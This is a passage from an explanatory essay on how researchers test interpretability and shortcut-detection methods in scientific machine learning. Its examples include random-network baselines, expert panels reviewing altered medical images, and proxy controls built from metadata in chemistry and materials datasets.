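These experiments measure how well a method finds the artifacts researchers chose to plant. The hospital tag is easy to find, since it occupies one small area and almost completely determines the prediction. The scanner differences that Bender and colleagues found extended across the image and into the tissue, and a model might rely slightly on each of several such differences. Of the three artifacts in the 2022 experiment, the blur is the most similar to these scanner differences, and it is the one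 the heatmaps missed. The methods are therefore probably worse at finding artifacts of this kind than their scores for the tag suggest.

In another respect, the experiment may have been too harsh. For the comparison on clean images, Adebayo and colleagues assumed that a user who did not suspect the artifact would see only images without it. But researchers in a discovery study usually examine the images they trained the model on, so they would eventually come across a visible tag.

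The main argument for planting artifacts is that nobody can score an explanation without knowing the right answer. Collecting real cases would not give an error rate, because researchers publish the shortcuts they find but don't know how many they miss. Experimenters can make planted artifacts more realistic, as Xing and colleagues did by choosing a correlation that plausibly occurs in hospitals. Patients with more fluid around their lungs are less mobile, so staff more often X-ray them lying down, which changes the view.

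### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis marked parts of its brain as predictive of the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some locations passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gathers similar results for neural networks. An untrained network has random weights and has not learned anything. Yet Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that heatmaps could look plausible even after they randomised a network's weights. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable features when they applied sparse autoencoders to untrained language models.

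The paper also includes a small demonstration using an untrained copy of BERT, a language model, and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual significance threshold. Correcting for the number of tests would filter out those correlations. But a linear probe also predicted sentiment better than guessing. Such a result can survive any correction because it is not due to chance: the words carry the sentiment, and the model's random weights preserve some of that information.

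### Running a random-network baseline

To find out what training contributed, researchers compare the trained network with random ones. They first choose a score for the explanation, such as the accuracy of a probe, and calculate it for the trained network. Then they give a network of the same design new random weights, repeat the entire analysis, including the training of the probe, and record the score again. They do this B times. The p-value is

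p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one, because 1/21 is about 0.048.

The paper applied this test to three probes, with 100 random networks each. In the first, every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. In the second, which identified parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

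The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the researchers kept the trained model's initial word representations and randomised only the later layers. The score was R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect. The initial representations alone gave about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The later layers had therefore learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

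The choice of baseline determines what the test can rule out. Comparing the trained network with one that has random weights tests whether training produced the result. Randomising one block of layers tests whether the result depends on that block, and comparing with a partly trained network shows what later training added. None of these baselines can distinguish a result that reflects biology from one that reflects data collection. A classifier that had learned to use the scanner for a diagnosis would still pass, because a random network has not learned to do that.

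### Explanations as estimates

The larger proposal in *The Dead Salmons* is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which forms it may take and how they measure its errors. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error,

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q),

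where D measures the difference between two answers. A question might be what the network would output if someone set a particular unit to zero. Researchers would report the error that remains, the uncertainty of the estimate and the alternatives they tested it against.

They would also report whether several explanations fit equally well. In the paper's tiny example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. "The signal goes through A" and "the signal goes through B" are equally simple, and both predict every output correctly. But if A is set to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that includes only A, so a correct account needs both units.

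The tissue world and the scanner world raised this same difficulty about nature. It also arises when researchers study the network itself, but it is easier to resolve there because they can intervene on any unit.

One objection is that better explanation methods will solve these problems without a new statistical framework. The paper replies that many improvements so far, such as limiting probe capacity and comparing results with random networks, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. It also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

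### Attention between genes

Comparisons with simple baselines have also weakened a popular interpretation of Geneformer and scGPT, two networks trained on gene activity measurements from tens of millions of cells. Their attention weights determine how much the network draws on one gene when it processes another, and some researchers have read a large weight as a sign that one gene regulates the other. A large weight could instead reflect co-expression, meaning that the two genes tend to be active in the same cells, perhaps because a third gene controls both.

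*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared attention weights with experiments in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time and recorded which others changed. Across 280 of these experiments in one type of human cell, Geneformer's attention identified the affected genes with an average AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.703 for ordinary correlation between the genes' activity.

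Both did worse than the variance of each gene's activity, which had an AUC of 0.881. Some genes vary a lot and tend to change whatever the biologists do. A ranking by variance is the same whichever gene they turn down, so it cannot show which gene regulates which. Kendiukhov combined variance with two other properties of single genes and reached an AUC of 0.895. Adding attention changed the AUC by less than 0.001.

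He also switched off the parts of the network, called attention heads, that best matched a database of known regulatory relationships. Switching off the top 50 of the 324 heads made no significant difference to the predictions, while switching off 20 at random lowered the AUC slightly, to 0.697.

In a second type of cell, attention outperformed correlation, with an AUC of about 0.75 against 0.66. But the properties of single genes alone reached 0.942, and attention again added almost nothing to them. Without this second comparison, researchers might have concluded that the model had learned gene regulation.

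Attention is only one part of these networks, so the knowledge might be elsewhere. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) looked for it in the activations of the same two models. Between 29% and 59% of the features matched known biological annotations, but specificity was only 6.2% for the effects of disturbing particular genes. The paper concludes that the models encode co-expression and biological pathways but not the causal logic of regulation.

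Kendiukhov acknowledges that his study has no decisive positive control. Nobody has shown that his tests would detect regulation in a model that had learned it, so the negative result could be partly due to the tests. He notes that the tests detected other differences between the scores and between cell types.

### A network that predicts orbits

A simulated world makes a positive control possible. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's laws and trained a network on ten million sequences of the planets' positions. The network predicted the next position in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

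Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like this by training it further to predict the force. They then summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers.

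Repeating the search on five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance. When the same search was applied to a control model trained with the true masses, relative positions and velocities as inputs, it recovered the correct law from every sample, so the search did not cause the failure.

In a similar experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on sequences of moves from the board game Othello and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong, but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. This suggests that the networks had kept enough information to do their original task, which did not require the whole board.

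Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the result on orbits to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. When Liu and colleagues probed the trained network, they could recover the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. They argue that a network without accurate positions cannot work out distances, let alone gravity.

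They then trained networks on simpler simulated orbits, using the coordinates directly and adding noise so that small errors would not accumulate. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With two, a probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100, the R² for the force was only about 0.9, but it was about 0.998 for the dimensions of the elliptical orbit. That network seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done before Newton explained why the orbits are ellipses.

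The reply shows that Vafa and colleagues did not find a general limit of neural networks. It is less useful to someone looking for an unknown law, because Liu and colleagues chose two positions already knowing that Newton's law needs no more. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) use the experiments with orbits and genes to argue that researchers should encourage models to learn mechanisms during training, instead of hoping to extract them afterwards. With an unknown law, researchers would have to guess which restrictions encourage the right mechanism. Choosing the most accurate network would not have worked for the orbits, because the networks that saw more past positions made better predictions than the one that had learned the force.

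## Expert reading of altered images of eyes, chests and embryos

Researchers who study a real disease can't check an explanation against a law they wrote themselves, as researchers who simulate orbits can, so they often ask experts whether the explanation makes sense. Lang and colleagues made this a formal procedure. Their software altered chest X-rays and photographs of eyes one visual property at a time, and a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists discussed what each change showed and why it might help a classifier.

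### How StylEx alters an image

The software, StylEx, starts from a trained classifier C, such as one that predicts low haemoglobin from a photograph of the eye. An encoder E turns each photograph x into a list of numbers, and a generator G turns the list back into a picture, G(E(x)). A further network, the discriminator, learns to tell these pictures from real photographs. Training adjusts the encoder and generator to minimise

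L_adv + 0.1 L_rec + 0.1 L_cls.

L_adv is high when the discriminator can recognise the generated pictures, and L_rec is high when a generated picture differs visibly from the original. L_cls measures the difference between the classifier's predictions for the original, C(x), and for the copy, C(G(E(x))).

The last term is meant to preserve faint signs. A generator trained only for appearance could leave out a slight paleness of the eye, because few viewers would notice. If the classifier relies on that paleness, a copy without it gets a different prediction and L_cls rises, so the generator learns to include it. For the same reason, the generator learns to include a collection artifact if the classifier relies on it.

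Lang and colleagues then searched the generator's 5,952 internal coordinates for those that move the prediction. They discarded 2,048 that tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each of the others by four standard deviations in 1,000 images, half from each class, and counted how often the prediction moved by more than 0.15. A coordinate passed if this happened in roughly 10% of the images in both classes, or 20% in one. Raising and lowering it also had to push the prediction in opposite directions, because a coordinate that doesn't do this may only be making the image look unnatural.

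Shifting a property by four standard deviations takes a typical image far outside that property's usual range. The altered images therefore make the property easy to see, but they do not show how much it matters in ordinary photographs.

### Eight tasks and one panel

The photographs of the front of the eye came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease in Los Angeles, so everyone photographed had diabetes. The retinal images came from UK Biobank, a health study of volunteers aged 40 to 69 when they joined. Hospitals in India and the United States supplied the chest X-rays.

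| Prediction | Image | AUC | Attributes that passed the search | Attributes the panel discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Front of eye | 0.87 | 4 | 2 |
| High long-term blood sugar | Front of eye | 0.70 | 3 | 2 |
| Low haemoglobin | Front of eye | 0.79 | 5 | 2 |
| Sex | Retina | 0.94 | 6 | 1 |
| Smoking | Retina | 0.71 | 3 | 1 |
| High blood pressure | Retina | 0.78 | 4 | 1 |
| Abnormal X-ray | Chest | 0.97 | 8 | 3 |
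| Black or other race | Chest | 0.96 | 9 | 3 |

Although Lang and colleagues aimed for an AUC of about 0.8, the classifiers for blood sugar and smoking fell well short of it.

The panel had time for only 15 of the 42 attributes. One expert for each type of image chose them, preferring changes that were easy to see, did not duplicate one another and looked physiologically plausible. The last criterion favours attributes that resemble biology, so the share of known signs among the 15 is a poor measure of how often StylEx finds real signs.

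Eight people reviewed the eye images and seven the X-rays. Each group included machine learning engineers, epidemiologists and a specialist in how people use technology, along with ophthalmologists for the eye images or a radiologist for the X-rays. For each attribute, they watched five animated examples that showed the prediction changing with the image. The clinicians described the change first, and then the social scientists commented. Everyone read all the notes and searched the literature before the group met. Six of the participants had co-written the study, including two who had developed the models.

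### Signs that doctors already knew

Seven of the 15 attributes matched known signs. Opaque spokes in the lens and a dimmer red reflection from the retina raised the prediction of cataract. Less prominent blood vessels in the conjunctiva, the membrane over the white of the eye, raised the prediction of low haemoglobin, and doctors already treat a pale conjunctiva as a sign of anaemia. In the retina, narrower arteries raised the prediction of high blood pressure, and wider veins raised the prediction of smoking. An enlarged left side of the heart and a widened area in the middle of the chest each raised the prediction of an abnormal X-ray.

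Lang and colleagues present these rediscoveries as evidence that the method works, but some are better evidence than others. The cataract labels came from notes ophthalmologists made when reviewing the patients' photographs, so finding the spokes shows that StylEx can recover what the labellers saw. The volunteers reported whether they smoked, and staff measured their blood pressure, so nobody's reading of the images influenced those labels. The veins and arteries are therefore better evidence that StylEx can find signs of something nobody had read from the picture.

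The panel thought lighting was unlikely to explain the pale conjunctiva because the screening programme used a consistent camera and protocol. That reason is weak on its own, because Bender and colleagues found that a classifier could tell apart scanners of the same make and model. The main support for the conjunctiva finding is the earlier medical evidence.

### Attributes the panel suspected

The panel suspected that five attributes came from something other than the biology of the condition. For eyeliner, Lang and colleagues had some evidence beyond the pictures. They had trained the haemoglobin classifier to also predict the person's sex and whether the person was over 60, so they could measure how each attribute changed all three predictions. The eyeliner attribute also raised the prediction that the person was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel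 suspected that sex was a confounder.

The effect on predicted sex does not prove this by itself. If more women than men have low haemoglobin, a real sign such as a pale conjunctiva could also raise both predictions. Eyeliner is a likely artifact because people put it on themselves. A stronger check would compare women of the same age. If sex and age explain the association, it should disappear among them. The classifier's division at 60 is too coarse for this check because it puts women of 30 and 59 in the same group.

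The finding about X-ray exposure is harder to assess because the paper contradicts itself. Lang and colleagues write in the abstract and discussion that underexposed images raised the prediction of abnormality, but in the results that darker, overexposed images did. The journal version of April 2024 still contains the contradiction.

The panel's explanation was that sicker patients often have portable bedside X-rays. This could fit either version, because these images can be underexposed or overexposed, though overexposure is more likely. Panel members also mentioned changes in hospital protocols and the tendency of digital images to be more exposed than film. They proposed analysing sitting and standing patients separately, which would show whether exposure still predicts abnormality among X-rays of the same type.

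Experts can easily explain a result that did not occur, as they did with corneal arcus, the pale ring around the cornea. The medical experts first saw this attribute without being told whether it raised or lowered the prediction of high blood sugar. They reasoned that it should raise the prediction, because the ring becomes more common with age and control of diabetes probably worsens over time. The ring actually lowered the prediction. Researchers who knew the dataset then helped the panel attribute this to a selection effect, since the programme referred its sickest patients elsewhere.

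Lang and colleagues report in their supplement that plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported this account. Such plots can show that the older patients in the programme were healthier, but not that referrals were the reason, since early deaths among people with severe diabetes could produce the same pattern.

Neither of the panel's two explanations for the effect of collarbone position matched the model's predictions. Collarbones appear higher in bedside X-rays, and Black patients in the United States are in hospital more often, so the panel expected high collarbones to raise the prediction of Black race, but they lowered it. The panel also considered curvature of the upper spine, which often accompanies low bone density and makes the collarbones appear lower. Low bone density is less strongly associated with Black patients than with White patients, so this explanation also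 implied that high collarbones would raise the prediction.

Counting the X-rays by view was more useful. In this dataset, 69% of the X-rays of Black patients used the front-to-back view typical of bedside imaging, compared with 76% of those of White patients. High collarbones may therefore have been associated with White patients because of how this hospital took its X-rays. The difference is modest, and Lang and colleagues still called for further investigation.

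The remaining candidate was the size of the upper lungs. Larger upper lungs made the model less likely to predict that a patient was Black. They can be a sign of chronic lung disease, but the panel noted that doctors may screen Black patients for it less often. The panel attributed variation in lung volume mainly to behaviour and environment.

### Findings the panel left open

Three attributes remained unresolved. One was the link between prominent bones and predicted race, where the panel would not choose between biology and environment as the explanation. The other two came from the eye images.

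Paler eyelid margins raised the prediction of high blood sugar. The panel suggested a disease of the meibomian glands, which release oil along the edge of the eyelid, because it is more common in people with diabetes. But everyone in this dataset had diabetes, so this explains the link only if the disease is also worse in people whose blood sugar is poorly controlled. Lang and colleagues cite some evidence that it is. The panel listed medication, irritants, hygiene and makeup as alternative explanations. An ophthalmologist could distinguish between some of these by examining the glands and photographing the same eyelids after removing any makeup.

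In the retinal images, more visible vessels in the choroid, a layer behind the retina, made the model more likely to predict that the person was male. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel suspected that the men and women in the dataset differed in short-sightedness or eye pigmentation. Elsewhere in the paper, Lang and colleagues describe what appears to be the same attribute as pigmentation that makes a prediction of female more likely, and count it as further evidence that the choroid differs between the sexes. Comparing men and women with similar eye length and pigmentation would help to decide between these explanations.

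### A missing feature in embryos

*Visual interpretability of image-based classification models by generative latent space disentanglement* (Rotem, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method, DISCOVER, to images of embryos from fertility treatment. After about five days an embryo becomes a blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells. Its outer layer, the trophectoderm, helps form the placenta. Inside are a fluid-filled cavity and a cluster of cells, the inner cell mass, which develops into the fetus. According to Medical Xpress' *Computational method sheds light on how AI helps doctors decipher medical images* (2024), embryologists at AIVF, a company that took part in the research, graded the embryos.

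In a conference abstract, Rotem, Gilboa and colleagues (2024) describe the data as 11,211 time-lapse videos from three clinics. They trained a classifier to separate high-quality from low-quality blastocysts. DISCOVER then learned a short list of numbers for each image. Each number was intended to control one visual property that matters to the classifier. Embryologists looked at pictures in which DISCOVER had exaggerated one property at a time, and named what they saw.

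The two most important properties were the size of the blastocyst and the quality of the trophectoderm. Rotem and colleagues confirmed both against the embryologists' evaluations. The third property was the appearance of the cavity, which was denser and more granular in embryos that the classifier rated highly. The inner cell mass was not among the properties identified, although the embryologists had used it to grade the embryos.

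Rotem and colleagues suggest that other properties may together have carried the same information as the inner cell mass. This could have happened in the classifier, which can reproduce most of the grades without using the inner cell mass if embryos with a good inner cell mass usually also have a good trophectoderm. It could also have happened in DISCOVER, if the software spread information about the inner cell mass over several numbers and none of them had a recognisable effect. A list of the top properties does not show which occurred. Covering or editing only the inner cell mass and recording whether the prediction changes would help distinguish them.

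A feature's absence from such a list is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores it, and weaker evidence that it is unimportant in nature. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Kritsotaki, Diamantidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 15,228 blastocysts in which live births became more frequent as scores for the inner cell mass rose. Anyone who treated DISCOVER's list as a complete account of a good embryo would therefore miss a feature that predicts births. If the method can miss a feature that helped determine the labels, it can also miss an artifact, such as a pattern left in the images by a particular microscope.

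The labels also limit what the positive findings mean. The classifier learned to predict which embryos embryologists grade highly, and its training included no data on pregnancies or births. The granular cavity might indicate a healthy embryo, or it might merely influence the grade embryologists assign. Medical Xpress quotes the company's chief executive as saying that measuring such properties can improve the choice of embryos for implantation. That claim would need data on what happened to the embryos after transfer.

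### Two dermatologists and five skin classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues asked experts to work under stricter conditions. The team examined five classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless growths that look like it. They used ordinary photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin.

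For each classifier and type of image, DeGrave and colleagues trained a generator to produce two versions of a picture, one that the classifier rated benign and one it rated malignant. Unlike StylEx, the generator could change several properties at once. Two dermatologists examined the pairs independently, in random order and without knowing the classifier's ratings. They first chose the version that looked more like melanoma, then described in their own words every difference they noticed. The researchers counted the descriptions over thousands of images.

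| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Raised the prediction of melanoma, with one exception | Established sign |
| Irregular network of pigment | Influenced three classifiers on dermoscopic images | Established sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually raised the prediction | Established sign |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Raised or lowered it, depending on the classifier | May reflect age or exposure to the sun, but absent from diagnostic guidelines |
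| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually lowered it on dermoscopic images | May reveal where on the body the lesion is |
| Pinker image | Raised or lowered it, depending on the classifier | Probably lighting or colour balance |

The exception for darker lesions was a classifier that its developers had trained only on ordinary photographs, and it appeared only on dermoscopic images.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested one of these readings. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recorded the new predictions. One classifier rated pinker images as more benign, with its output falling by as much as 0.17, while another rated them as more malignant. Both directions matched what the dermatologists had noted. The researchers could not repeat the test for most other attributes, because no existing technique reliably alters a feature such as a pigment network without changing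 anything else.

The colour test also helps show whether the classifiers used skin colour as a suppressor. A classifier might use the colour of the surrounding skin to correct the lesion's colour for the lighting, as the model in the earlier example subtracted the brightness of a blank border. Its prediction would then barely change when the colour of the whole image shifts. These predictions did change, so the classifiers were not simply correcting for the light. Pinker images also moved the classifiers' predictions in opposite directions. A pinker image cannot make melanoma both more and less likely among the same lesions, so at least one classifier had learned an association that does not hold for them.

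In ordinary photographs, the classifiers were more likely to predict melanoma when the skin around the lesion was darker, but here the experts could not tell what had darkened it. The generator may have changed the lighting, the camera settings or the skin tone, which can look alike in a picture. DeGrave and colleagues considered each possibility a concern because any of them could lead the classifiers to treat people with dark skin differently.

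### How much a panel's judgement can establish

A plausible mechanism is evidence that an attribute is real only if experts are less likely to find one for an artifact. Suppose a panel finds a biological mechanism for 90% of real attributes and 80% of artifacts, and half of the attributes it sees are real. Finding a mechanism then raises the chance that an attribute is real from 50% to only 53%. If the panel found mechanisms for just 10% of artifacts, the chance would rise to 90%.

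Lang and colleagues did not measure these rates, but several of their cases suggest that experts find explanations easily. The medical experts could explain why corneal arcus would raise predicted blood sugar before they learned that it lowered the prediction. The explanation based on portable X-rays could fit either higher or lower exposure. Published research can also support opposite explanations. DeGrave and colleagues point out that dermatologists have associated redness around a lesion both with melanoma and with some of its harmless lookalikes.

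Researchers could estimate how readily a panel of experts accepts false findings by mixing in attributes whose direction they have secretly reversed. If the experts explained the reversed attributes as confidently as the real ones, their explanations would carry no information about direction. The reversed attributes would serve as a control for the panel, as a random network does for a probe. A simpler method is to ask the experts to predict the direction before telling them, and the corneal arcus case shows that this can expose a wrong explanation.

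Experts' approval is also a poor guide to whether a model gets the right answer. In *Investigating discrepancies in accuracy, agreement and interpretability for single-frame embryo classification tasks*, Kakulavarapu, Delbarre and colleagues (2026) asked three embryologists to rate heatmaps from two networks that identified the stage of an embryo's development, without telling them whether the networks had answered correctly. The embryologists rated all of one network's heatmaps for five-cell embryos "good", but only 43% of its answers were right. They rated 70% of the other network's heatmaps for embryos at the morula stage, a compact ball of cells, "poor", yet it classified 95% of those images correctly.

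The test set contained only 31 embryos, and heatmaps show less than altered images do. A network could also focus on the right cells and miscount them, so a good heatmap is not necessarily misleading when the answer is wrong. The audit of skin classifiers supports the same conclusion, however, because the classifier that agreed best with the dermatologists about which altered image looked malignant was not the most accurate one.

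Experts can report only what they notice and have words for. Lang and colleagues found changes that their specialists could see but not describe, and DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that dermatologists may overlook patterns that only a machine would use. An artifact such as faint sensor noise could change a prediction without any of the experts mentioning it.

### What a mixed panel contributes

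Lang and colleagues would accept much of this criticism. They state that their method does not assess causes, and they present the panel's conclusions as hypotheses for other studies to test. On that view, it is useful for a panel to propose several mechanisms, because each one gives researchers something to measure.

Lang and colleagues also argue that technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed some of the associations. Their notes on the discussions partly support this. The engineers described the eyeliner attribute simply as eye makeup, and a medical expert connected it with sex and haemoglobin, so clinicians alone might have caught this confounder. The social scientists added that the result might differ with darker skin or another colour of eyeliner. The clinicians did not catch the selection effect behind corneal arcus, which emerged only when people who knew how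 the screening programme worked joined the discussion. For prominent bones, the medical expert thought of bone density, and the social scientists pointed out that nutrition and environment can change it.

The panel was most useful when its members knew how the data had been collected. A specialist in eye disease can say whether a pale eyelid is consistent with diabetes, but someone who has worked in the clinic is more likely to know which patients it sent elsewhere. This knowledge helps a panel raise suspicions more than it helps dismiss them. A suspected artifact usually leads to a specific comparison, such as repeating the analysis within one type of X-ray. If nobody on the panel can think of an artifact, there may be none, or there may be one that nobody present knows about.

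## Control predictions from metadata, random features and impossible outcomes

Researchers can test a suspected artifact without asking experts whether it is plausible, by training a second model on the artifact alone and measuring how well it predicts the outcome. *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning* (Chuang and Keiser, 2018) recommends controls of this kind as a counterpart to laboratory controls. If a chemist's experiment still works without the key ingredient, the original result was not evidence that the ingredient mattered.

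In the hospital with two scanners, the control would be a model whose only input is the scanner's number. In the tissue world, each scanner took images of 250 sick and 250 healthy people, so the control has an AUC of 0.5, compared with 0.80 for the image model. The scanner therefore cannot account for the image model's accuracy. In the scanner world, both models have an AUC of 0.80. Because the control achieves this without any information about tissue, the image model's accuracy is no evidence that the disease changes the tissue.

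This does not prove that the image model used an artifact. At the hospital where a nurse sends people with bright tissue to scanner 2, predicting from the scanner's number also gives 0.80, even though the disease does brighten the tissue. When a control succeeds, researchers can no longer cite accuracy as evidence for their hypothesis, but the hypothesis may still be true.

If a control fails to predict the outcome, that rules out only the artifact tested, in the form tested. *Mask of Truth* reports that networks still performed well on masked chest X-rays, which is strong evidence of shortcuts. It found no sign of a shortcut when it made the same comparison on photographs used to detect glaucoma, but warns that one could be hidden there.

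### Materials predicted from authors, journals and years

Much of the data on new materials comes from published papers, and research groups specialise. A model that recognises the ingredients a group usually uses could guess a material's performance from the group's past results. *Clever Materials* (Jablonka, 2026) tested this possibility on five prediction tasks.

He used chemical descriptors, which are numbers that summarise a material's composition or structure. For each task, he trained a direct model to predict the property from the descriptors. He trained another model to predict the paper's authors, journal and year from the same descriptors. A third, the proxy model, predicted the property from only the predicted authors, journal and year. He repeated this ten times, holding out a different tenth of the data each time. He never gave the proxy model the true authors, journal or year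 for a held-out material.

The descriptors contained information about who published a material and when. For molecules used in light-emitting displays, the model correctly named an author from among the 1,000 most prolific about 55% of the time. For one set of metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals of metal and organic parts, it predicted the year of publication to within about two years on average.

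The proxy model's success at predicting the properties varied.

| Property | Entries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a solar cell is among the 10% most efficient (perovskites, a class of crystals) | 4,753 | Accuracy 0.900 for the proxy model, 0.899 for the direct model |
| Whether a metal-organic framework is among the 10% most stable under heat | 3,131 | Accuracy 0.901 for the proxy model, 0.923 for the direct model |
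| Whether a metal-organic framework survives the removal of its solvent | 2,179 | Accuracy 0.655 for the proxy model, above the baseline but below the direct model |
| Wavelength of the light that a display molecule emits | 2,119 | The proxy model's error lies between those of the baseline and the direct model |
| Capacity of a battery material | 33,701 | The proxy model does no better than always predicting the average |

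Accuracy is a poor measure for the solar cells, which look like the clearest case, because only 10% of them are positive. Among 1,000 cells, 100 are in the top tenth, so a model that always predicts "no" is right 900 times and scores 0.90. A model that finds 50 of the 100 best cells and wrongly picks 50 others also scores 0.90, but unlike the first, it could save a laboratory a lot of work. The scores of 0.900 and 0.899 therefore don't show that either of Jablonka's models learned anything about efficient cells.

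His baseline hides this problem because it assigns "yes" at random to about 10% of the cells. Its expected accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which makes both models look much better than guessing.

The proxy and direct models' accuracies for heat stability look similar, but comparing them with a baseline that always predicts "no" also changes the interpretation here. Per 1,000 frameworks, the baseline makes 100 errors, the proxy model 99 and the direct model 77. The direct model apparently learned something about stability that the proxy model did not.

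Jablonka recognises that the choice of measure matters and compares several in his appendix. For heat stability, he reports that the effect shrinks or disappears under another measure, or when the models predict the decomposition temperature itself. For the solar cells, the size of the effect also depends on the measure. The solvent result depends less on the measure. The proxy model beat the simple baselines on every measure and came close to the direct model on some, such as precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct). For the display molecules, the proxy model fell between the baseline and the direct model across the measures of error. The solvent and display-molecule results, which Jablonka calls moderate, are therefore better evidence that bibliographic information can predict a property than the near-ties in accuracy for heat stability and solar cells.

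An artifact can be visible in the data and still have no connection with the outcome. The descriptors predicted the year of a battery paper better than guessing, but knowing the likely source did not help to predict capacity.

Where the proxy model does well, there are at least two possible reasons. A skilled group may get high efficiencies from any material because it makes cells carefully, in which case the group is a confounder. Alternatively, some compositions may really be more efficient and skilled groups may choose them, much as the nurse chose a scanner for patients with bright tissue. Jablonka claims only that the datasets do not rule out a non-chemical explanation. He recommends testing models on groups or years that are absent from the training data.

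### Recognising the chemist from the molecule

A weakness of this proxy model design is that the model guesses bibliographic details from chemical descriptors, so its guesses may also contain chemical information. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley ran a similar test on drug-like molecules and measured how much chemical information the guesses contained.

The idea came from a meeting in which an experienced chemist glanced at some compounds and recognised one as typical of a particular colleague. Blevins and Quigley took molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of compounds and their measured effects on proteins, and linked each molecule to the authors who reported it. They kept 1,815 authors who each had more than 30 publications and 600 molecules. A classifier then predicted each molecule's authors from its fingerprint, a list of 2,048 ones and zeros that record which small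 chemical fragments are present.

The classifier's top prediction was correct for 27% of the molecules, and one of its top five was correct for 60%. For a baseline based only on how often each author appeared, the top-five figure was 0.15%. Blevins and Quigley kept all molecules with the same core structure together in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier could not succeed just by matching closely related molecules.

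The next models were trained to predict whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Each model received the protein's name and one description of the molecule. The table shows the average over five random splits of the data.

| Description of the molecule | AUC |
|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 0.517 |
| Probabilities for the 1,815 authors | 0.652 |
| Structural fingerprint | 0.656 |
| Author probabilities and fingerprint | 0.658 |

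The gap of 0.004 between the author probabilities and the fingerprint is tiny compared with the variation between divisions, which had a standard deviation of more than 0.06. The low score for molecular weight suggests that the protein's name contributes little on its own. The fingerprint did slightly better on average precision, which gives more weight to the molecules ranked most likely to be active. It scored 0.430, compared with 0.399 for the author probabilities and 0.249 for guessing.

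Blevins and Quigley conclude that a model can predict activity largely by inferring what the chemists were trying to make. A chemist who has spent years designing molecules to block one protein will publish many that do, so the chemist's identity is a good clue to the target.

But the author probabilities also contain chemical information. Blevins and Quigley trained simple probes to predict individual fingerprint entries from them, with a median AUC of about 0.9. They take this as a sign that the molecules in public databases fall into a narrow range of chemists' styles, so that knowing the style largely determines the structure. The 1,815 probabilities may instead be a compressed description of the structure they were computed from, in which case the activity model might be using ordinary chemistry in a different format.

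To separate these readings, researchers could sort the molecules into 1,815 groups by structure, regardless of who made them, and predict activity from the probabilities for those groups instead. If the predictions were equally good, authorship would have nothing to do with the result. Researchers could also give the model the true authors. Jablonka did something like this for the display molecules and found that the real bibliographic details predicted wavelength about as well as the guessed ones. The real details contain no descriptors, so a compressed copy of the chemistry cannot explain that result, but research groups that specialise in one colour of emitter still could.

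The structural model in the comparison is also deliberately simple. An AUC of 0.656 leaves a lot of room for improvement, and a better model might use structural information that the author probabilities lack. Blevins and Quigley recommend testing such models on molecules from authors who do not appear in the training data.

### Reaction yields predicted from random numbers

Replacing the real measurements with random numbers is a more drastic control. If the model still does well, its performance cannot come from the content of the measurements. In a 2019 talk, *the logic of exclusions*, Keiser called this the "straw model" and asked whether a model breaks when researchers remove what matters. He and Chuang had used it in 2018 to challenge a prominent study of chemical reactions.

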